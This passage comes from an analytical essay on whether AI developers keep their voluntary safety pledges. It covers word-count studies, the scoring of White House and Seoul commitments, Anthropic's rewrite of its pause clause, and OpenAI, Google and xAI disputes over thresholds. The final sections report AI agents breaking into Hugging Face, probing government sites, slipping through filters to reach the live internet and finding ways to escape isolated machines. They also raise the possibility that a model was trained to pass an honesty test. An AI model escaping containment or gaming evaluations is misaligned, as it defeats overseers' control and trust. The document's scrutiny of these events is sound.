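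It would be more worrying if a pledge's text stayed the same while the company's practice changed. Suppose a company's framework requires tests before every "major release", but the company now makes small weekly updates to its model instead. The rule no longer applies to anything, though nobody has broken or amended it. To find such cases, an observer would need dated records of both what the company wrote and what it did.

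### Counting and interpreting words

Researchers studied corporate language about AI well before the first frontier safety framework. A 2019 survey of AI guidelines by Jobin and colleagues found that organisations used the same terms but meant different things by them. In 2022 the media scholar Luke Munn called AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Both works examined older documents that contained few tests or thresholds, so they don't settle whether the newer frameworks have the same faults.

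*Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) tracks the vocabulary of 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained the word "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and ethics-related words seven times. The article that used ethics-related words most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics".

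OpenAI wrote differently for academics. Wilfley and colleagues found words related to "ethics" in 31 (17%) of a further 180 research publications that OpenAI staff had written alone or with others. Two of the three publications that used these words most had co-authors from outside the company.

The study concludes that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, but word counts can't establish that. The counts are totals, so "safety" may have grown partly because OpenAI published more, although that wouldn't explain why "ethics" stayed so rare. More importantly, moving from "ethics" to "safety" could give a company's promises more literal content, because a safety test has a result, while people can argue indefinitely about whether a product is ethical. The study also found that the phrases around "safety" became more procedural. From 2016 to 2018 OpenAI wrote of a "concrete safety problem",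 and by 2025 "safety testing" and "safety check" were common. The change could mean that the company had more procedures or more set phrases.

A smaller finding comes closer to a sign of ritual. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "ethics and safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. If editors apply a label regardless of content, readers learn nothing from it. But an article can discuss an ethical question without using the word, and a label that covers two subjects will naturally include some articles about only one.

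De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read fewer documents more closely. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took 25 documents from each company. The 75 documents included blog posts, help pages and opinion pieces. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the language of a text supports someone's authority, and coded both the topics and how the companies presented them.

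They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but seldom said who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies also presented safety as a process that would never be finished. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it would go on learning after release. That is true, and concealing it would be worse, but presenting safety this way makes failure hard to define, because a company can describe any bad outcome as another lesson. A pledge to keep improving tests is almost impossible to break, unlike a pledge to finish specific tests before release.

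De and colleagues looked only at public material and acknowledge that their readings cannot be generalised. Their method also makes some findings likely, because researchers who look for corporate authority in corporate blog posts will usually find it. Without a comparison with other industries, it is unclear whether AI companies are vaguer about accountability than, say, carmakers. A company's help page is also a poor guide to the promises in its safety framework, which may include definite tests.

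Progress reports would make a better sample, because a company publishes them to tell readers what it did about an earlier promise. A sentence such as "We tested four models, and in March we delayed one of them for three weeks" can be checked, while "We remain committed to rigorous testing" only repeats the promise. A researcher could mark the checkable sentences in each year's report and see whether their share was falling. A company might have security reasons to omit some facts, such as the details of a successful attack, but hardly the number of models it had tested.

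### What a text cannot show

Suppose one company's framework says only that it "may pause" development, but its head of safety can stop any release and has done so twice. Another company has published exact thresholds that nobody there has looked at since. Anyone who scored only the two texts would rank the second company higher, even though the first does more to restrain its releases. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that its scores may underrate companies that do more than they write and overrate those that write more than they do. The scores also depend on whether a commitment is present, not on its quality, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that it had set much too high.

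Companies may find it easier to use strong wording when they don't expect to have to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regarded as leading in model capabilities. These smaller developers may have better ideas about governance, or they may find it easy to promise drastic action over a danger that their models are far from posing.

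Scoring can also change the commitments it measures. Once investors and journalists start to compare percentages, a company can raise its score by adding sentences that match the criteria, whether or not anyone intends to act on them. Zhu's proposal that companies list every material change to their commitments has a similar weakness, because a company might list so many trivial edits that readers struggle to find the important changes.

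### How people treat the pledge

Some outsiders still take these documents literally. The SaferAI researchers reviewed a little over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores. The Midas Project, a non-profit mentioned by Zhu, keeps a log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. They probably wouldn't go to this trouble if everyone already treated the frameworks as ritual speech. But Soviet dissidents also took official texts literally, and most people ignored them. The more informative reactions come from customers, officials and employees who have to deal with a pledge in their ordinary work.

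How people react to a known breach is probably the best single sign, because nobody expects a company to keep a pledge that is only ritual. Comparing the reaction with how people respond to the same company's other broken promises is better than counting news reports, since reporters ignore most of what companies do. If customers complain for weeks when a new model is late, but nobody asks about a missing safety report, then they take the release date more literally than the safety pledge. The observer would have to check that customers knew the report was missing. The company's own reply matters too. Even an angry denial is a good sign, because a company that insists it kept its promise accepts that it could have broken it.

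One sign is how people inside the company respond to questions about what the pledge requires. For example, an engineer might ask whether a slightly retrained model counts as a "new model" and so needs the full set of tests. Where the pledge works, somebody with authority answers, and the next engineer can look up the answer. If colleagues instead tell the engineer not to overthink it, they are treating the question much as normal Soviet people treated someone who wanted to discuss the wording of a resolution. But they may also say this because they already know the answer. An interviewer could check by asking each of them separately whether the retrained model needs the tests. The question was naive if they all agree, but if their answers differ, it was a good question that nobody wanted to deal with.

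Jokes are harder to interpret, because surgeons can make fun of a safety checklist and still go through it before every operation. It helps to look at what makes the joke funny. A joke about the manager who skipped a test works only if everyone knows the test was compulsory. But staff who announce on their way to lunch that they are "pausing as appropriate" are relying on everyone knowing that the phrase commits nobody to anything.

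Outsiders seldom hear either kind of joke. A company can refuse access to researchers, and employees who agree to talk may be unusually unhappy or loyal. Memories also change, as Yurchak found, so messages staff sent one another in the week before a release would be better evidence than interviews five years later. A lawsuit might make those messages public.

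## How many of the promises that can be checked have been kept?

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it has published, though they seldom see its internal messages. In the most thorough count so far, companies had publicly shown by the end of 2024 that they were keeping about half of their promises to the White House. For the other half, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

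### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*: the fifteen that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. For each indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

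OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was about 53%. The exact figure varies, but not by enough to matter much. The published paper gives 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, the abstract of the longer online version gives 53%, and the company scores listed in the published paper average 52.5%.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The results section puts this average at 22.9%, but it could not have exceeded 21% because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.

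A zero means only that the search found too little evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they kept their commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A few weeks after the cut-off, Inflection, one of the eleven, answered questions about its progress from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. It said that it encrypted its weights and let only staff with extra background checks handle them. If so, its zero reflected a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of security. Palantir, which also scored zero, told the Brennan Center that developing such models was not a core part of its business, so it had few weights to protect.

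Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but half made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. Inflection received full marks, although it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was still 84%, the best result for any commitment.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

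Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76% of them. This is decent agreement but not high, since two people awarding points at random to about half the cases would agree half the time. The group settled the remaining cases by discussion and attributed many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may behave better, or large companies may publish more. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched the early signers' existing business practices. If so, a high score partly shows that a company promised what it was already doing.

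Companies with low scores may have changed more than those with high scores. Stability AI, which scored 37%, signed in September 2023 and told the Brennan Center that in June 2024 it had set up an internal programme to attack its own models. Defenders of aspirational talk would predict roughly this, though the company might have set up the programme without signing.

### A promise with a deadline

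The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. This promise is very easy to check, because it only requires seeing whether each company had a framework on its website by the day of the summit.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds.

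The ten companies failed in different ways. xAI had released a draft framework that month, while Mistral had none. The letter grades also depend on the Midas Project's opinion of each document's quality, so whether a company had a framework is firmer evidence than its grade.

Four more companies had joined by the time METR compared the frameworks in December 2025. A list kept by the same organisation, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what the twenty signatories had published by about then:

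| What the company had published | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A document of another kind | 2 | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

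Ten of the original sixteen companies therefore had a framework about ten months after the deadline. The other six had either nothing or, like IBM and Samsung, something that METR did not accept as a framework for severe risks.

None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a safety framework. They may still have tested their models. Zhang and colleagues explain that, since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers of models that could influence public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release. But those assessments mostly cover content and ordinary security, while the Seoul promise was about catastrophic risks.

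### Grades from seven reviewers

The most recent scoring, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers much more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

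Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, so a company could get a low grade for lacking good practices it had never promised to adopt. The grades therefore can't serve as a count of kept promises. The reviewers' comments are more useful. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which they called "moving goalposts".

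Such changes also make it harder to measure how often companies keep their word, because a researcher who checks conduct against the current text will find no breach of a deleted promise. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because no company could rewrite the White House text on its own.

The Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project campaign on AI policy and have an interest in drawing attention to failures. The institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. People who expect a catastrophe may well grade more harshly than others. Their views matter less for the companies' ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the first three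 places in Wang and colleagues' study, though in a different order.

But in both studies, companies earn credit for publishing. According to Axios, four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey. The three companies that failed are all among them. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but a careful company that didn't answer would also have missed some chances to earn credit. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't disclose the evaluations.

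Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk. The objection has some merit for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, since a company can release its weights and also publish a framework.

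### What companies said when somebody asked

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their eight commitments included transparency to the public. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies reported about their commitments on three occasions. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, 85% provided some information. Fewer than half wrote a progress update for the accord's website, and twelve answered an email from the Brennan Center that December. On average, the companies addressed about two-thirds of their commitments.

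The Brennan Center rated each answer and accepted every factual claim as true. According to its methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report on that occasion. Most of the bad ratings therefore reflect silence, as many of Wang and colleagues' zeros may. Silence is harder to excuse here because the companies had promised to be transparent and had been asked directly.

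The Brennan Center also asked the companies that had signed the White House commitments about them, and published their emailed replies. Some replies give many details for which an outsider could at least request records. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before the American election. Microsoft reported training more than three thousand people in over twenty countries to recognise deceptive AI content. Google went through the commitments one by one.

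Other answers mostly restated the pledge. The chip designer Arm wrote that it would "remain committed to partnering with the wider coalition". X had told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Inflection wrote that it planned to provide public reports on its models, a year and a half after promising them to the White House. It had also promised testing by outsiders, and answered that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams". Inflection was offering new promises as progress on old ones. Yet its admission in the same email that it had no watermarking system was one of the plainest statements in the collection.

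Even a precise number may be weak evidence of whether a company kept its promise. TikTok said that, of the videos it removed in one quarter for breaking its rules on integrity and authenticity, it found over 97% before anyone reported them. A reader can't tell from this how many misleading videos TikTok missed, or how many of the removed videos were made with AI. OpenAI's examples of helping citizens understand AI included stories about corporate customers such as Moderna and the job site Indeed. The accord set no common measures, so each company could choose what to count.

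Some companies announced that they had kept a commitment when outsiders disagreed. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say whether these covered flaws in its AI systems. Wang and colleagues had more praise for a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what it says it has done to meet it. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic did those things, but critics can examine each claim separately.

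### Do companies keep specific promises more often?

Wang and colleagues' scores don't show that companies kept their definite promises and neglected only the vague ones. The table lists some of their indicators, with a judgement of whether an outsider could tell from the wording what would count as keeping the promise.

| Promise | Clear what counts? | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
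| Report what models can do | Mostly | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | Yes | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | Partly | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | Partly | 7 |
| Share information with government | Partly | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | No | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Yes | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | No | 0 |

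The two vaguest promises scored badly, but so did the quite specific promise of a programme to detect insider threats. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are an even clearer exception. A company either offers these rewards or doesn't, and it has good reason to advertise them because nobody can respond to an offer they haven't heard of. Yet companies earned only 34% of the points for this commitment, and eight earned none.

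Cost and commercial advantage seem to explain the scores better. A company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same consortium, run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership didn't oblige them to tell anyone about a dangerous result. Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven companies that a forum had shared information about risks. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, because both had agreements giving the institute access to their models.

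The comparison is rough because nobody has rated all 30 indicators for specificity and tested the relationship. Vague wording can also make scores too high or too low. Scorers may credit almost any effort to "protect children", while a company that has empowered its safety team may have no obvious way to prove it. For example, the zero in the last row looks harsh because Microsoft and OpenAI had helped pay for AI lessons for older adults under a scheme that began in May 2024.

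Specific wording makes a broken promise easier to identify. METR could name the companies that had not published a framework. Fourteen companies received no credit for empowering their safety teams, but nobody could say which of them had broken that promise. People also read specific wording more carefully. The Brennan Center's email asked for replies by "Monday, January 16th", and staff at Arm, Microsoft, Palantir and Stability AI all wrote back to ask which day was correct, because 16 January 2025 was a Thursday.

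## What did companies do when a pledge became costly to keep?

A safety pledge is easy to keep until the company wants to do something the pledge forbids. In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers reached that point or expected to. A company in this position can openly rewrite the pledge, reinterpret it without changing the wording, ignore it, or obey it.

| What the company did | What it suggests about the words | What else could explain it |
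|---|---|---|
| Revised them openly | Somebody might have held the company to the old text | The company learned that the old rule was badly designed |
| Reinterpreted them | The company wants its conduct to match the text, but the text no longer settles what it must do | The wording was unclear from the start |
| Ignored them | They are ritual if nobody minds, and an ordinary broken promise if people do | Oversight or delay |
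| Obeyed them | They bind the company | The company would have done the same without them |

A pledge that has become pure ritual doesn't need to be revised when it goes unmet. Soviet officials in the 1970s kept the slogan "Our goal is communism" even though the country was getting no closer to it, because hardly anyone was comparing the slogan with the facts. A company that publicly rewrites a promise and accepts the criticism presumably expects someone to make that comparison. The new version may still commit the company to less.

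### Anthropic rewrites its pause clause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models outpaced its safeguards. The promise always had an exception based on what rivals did. Williams and Freund trace the promise through its later versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals' conduct mattered |
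|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fell behind its models | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | It might lower its safeguards if any developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only in two scenarios that depend on rivals | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards and it did not |
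| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two scenarios | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

Anthropic had started from strict safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it starts from more modest safeguards and adopts stricter ones if rivals do, or if it is well ahead. The company also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These recommendations include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did.

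Some readers took the new text to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause in any other situation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It described the change as minor, and it was, because the company could already pause without the policy saying so. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is slightly more favorable to pausing, but if Anthropic released a dangerous model and was asked about the clause, it could say that it had strongly considered pausing.

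### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was that one careful company cannot keep the world safe by pausing. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose whether to pause.

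In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic added that governments had become less interested in safety, and that the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for any company to build alone.

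Anthropic had never properly defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could also have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. The pause clause would then have stayed in the policy unchanged but never applied. The company wrote that it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, but the option it describes is a plausible way for a pledge to become ritual, and the company chose a more embarrassing one instead.

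The old clause also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but the same pressure could affect any firm commitment when the company that made it also runs the tests. If crossing a threshold would stop work worth billions of dollars, people at the company have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

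Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with one that the old policy had treated as a later stage: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

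The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had promised when it launched the previous model to report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced the model. Anthropic has had to revise the replacement threshold repeatedly. In version 3.4 it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

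### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic abandoned binding commitments once they became inconvenient. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would do this, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

Nobody has documented a case in which the old policy required a pause and Anthropic kept going. Anthropic had also accepted some burden to follow the policy. In May 2025, it applied the next level of safeguards although it was unsure whether its latest models had crossed the threshold for them. The charge against Anthropic therefore has to be that it had no right to withdraw the pause requirement, not that it breached the requirement.

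Warning people that you will break a promise is better than breaking it without notice, but it still lets them down, particularly if they turned down alternatives because of it. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which makes the change less clearly a broken promise, but some people had relied on the pause clause in deciding how far to trust the company. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression that the clause was binding and failed to correct it.

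Karnofsky described the change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause. The critics are right to object to that word, because the commitment was explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy did include an exception in case rivals were careless, but it was in a footnote.

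Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the clause, obey it and fall behind. It could keep the clause and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added hardly any risk. Or it could drop the clause and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also welcomed two new duties. Anthropic must now publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that includes its reasons for going ahead.

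Their argument is persuasive only if Anthropic would never have paused, and they say they already thought a pause unlikely. They also recognise that the clause was valuable if they were wrong, because releasing a model despite an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, and a real pause might have persuaded governments that the danger was serious. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release probably won't have either effect.

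Two specialists in AI governance admitted that they had stopped expecting Anthropic to keep the industry's best-known pause promise even before the company withdrew it, while other readers felt betrayed. The promise seems to have been becoming ritual for only part of its audience.

The new goals are less binding than the old clause but easier to check. Anthropic calls them public goals, not "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them. One of these, to launch some ambitious security research projects, was undemanding because it only required starting them. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

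Anthropic had assessed its own compliance before, in October 2024, when it listed the ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the first version of its policy. The list included a round of tests that finished three days late, so someone at the company was clearly reading the policy literally. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Reading the policy literally had therefore led to a looser rule, though perhaps a more sensible one.

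### OpenAI finds its own rule ambiguous

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project concerned a policy that the company had left in place. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment as well as against hackers. A model with unintended aims is more dangerous if it can also break into computers.

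OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard the framework required. In its defence, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a long task without supervision.

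The phrase in the introduction doesn't settle the matter, because "associated safeguards" might mean only the safeguards against misuse by hackers. The concession on page 29 counts against OpenAI, though a careful lawyer might have added it to anticipate an objection. Two outside readers, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was unambiguous. OpenAI did not claim that the text clearly supported its own reading. The Midas Project therefore has the better case on the wording. Even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI had written it and could have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, for much the same reason.

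Even if OpenAI was right about what its rule meant, the company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. The safeguards would then depend on a condition that nobody could reliably test, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the rule. When Anthropic faced inconclusive tests the year before, it applied stricter safeguards until it knew more, whereas OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason why stricter safeguards did not apply.

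This is fairly close to what Yurchak described. OpenAI assigned the classification and published the report, as its framework required, but the duty that was supposed to follow remained open to interpretation. Unlike a Komsomol secretary who reported a rock concert as youth work, however, OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. Failing to follow its framework could also have legal consequences under California's SB 53.

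Google faced a similar question that month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that it had also carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

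In ordinary English, a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance, although one set of reasoning puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. If Google's second answer is accurate, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the first answer was a needless attempt to show that the promise didn't apply. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model, but Google has not confirmed it.

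### xAI releases a model above its limit

xAI's draft framework of February 2025, published just in time for the Seoul deadline, consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher reports no explanation for the delay.

The August version set a numerical limit, which most frameworks lack. xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The limit was lenient but easy to understand. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

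xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models often act on their own, and a person may not check every step. The explanation would also have been more convincing as part of the rule. A company can reasonably limit a threshold to chatbots, but it should do so before one of its other models fails the test.

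It is hard to say whether xAI ignored its rule or reinterpreted it. OpenAI could at least argue that its framework had two possible readings, but nothing in Gallagher's account of xAI's rule suggests an exception for coding. Still, xAI gave a reason, which means it accepted that somebody might expect the rule to apply. If the threshold had been purely ritual, xAI would not have needed to explain itself.

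xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, one point under the company's own limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also places it just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of lying.) The score fits two explanations. xAI may have made the model more honest to meet the limit, which would mean the limit had begun to work as intended, or it may have trained the model to pass this particular test.

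### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that. A delay this expensive gives outsiders far better evidence of a company's commitment than its signature on a pledge. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

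It is less clear that OpenAI was obeying a pledge. The company said it slowed down because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI acted more because of the break-in than because of its pledge, even if its actions also satisfied the pledge. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It didn't decide that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. Its announcement cites no clause that required the two-week pause, and OpenAI wrote that it wanted time to meet its own standards.

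The framework still had some effect. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for the model's training and testing. Much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August because it did not yet meet that standard. A category in a published document had therefore stopped particular work within days. OpenAI confirmed the classification, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The classification meant that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

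The second pause came after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's filters. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked that the gap was closed and looked for others by attacking the system.

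*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Bad publicity may have influenced the decision, or at least its timing. But according to the incident report, OpenAI stopped work because an assumption in its safety case turned out to be false. Someone was treating the safety case as a set of claims about the world, though it was an internal document and not a public pledge.

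The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and left the judgement to itself.

### Rules written after the event

OpenAI's public rules had not kept up with what it was doing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

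Some of the new working rules are more definite than anything in the earlier public pledges. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported this as a requirement to pause immediately, which is slightly firmer than OpenAI's wording. Even so, the rule specifies who must act, under which condition and by when, so an investigator with the logs could find out whether the teams had followed it. OpenAI did not say what would happen to a team that let the activity continue.

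The broader principles are still less binding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

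OpenAI first stopped its training runs, then published guidelines about when training should stop. Defenders of aspirational talk expect the reverse, that a company will announce an ideal and then grow into it. Rules written after a failure have an advantage, because their writers know exactly what they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company's own models attacked the new defences and found further ways to escape from isolated machines and reach the internet. The risk is that a company will write good rules to prevent a repeat of the last incident but rely on its own discretion when a different one occurs.

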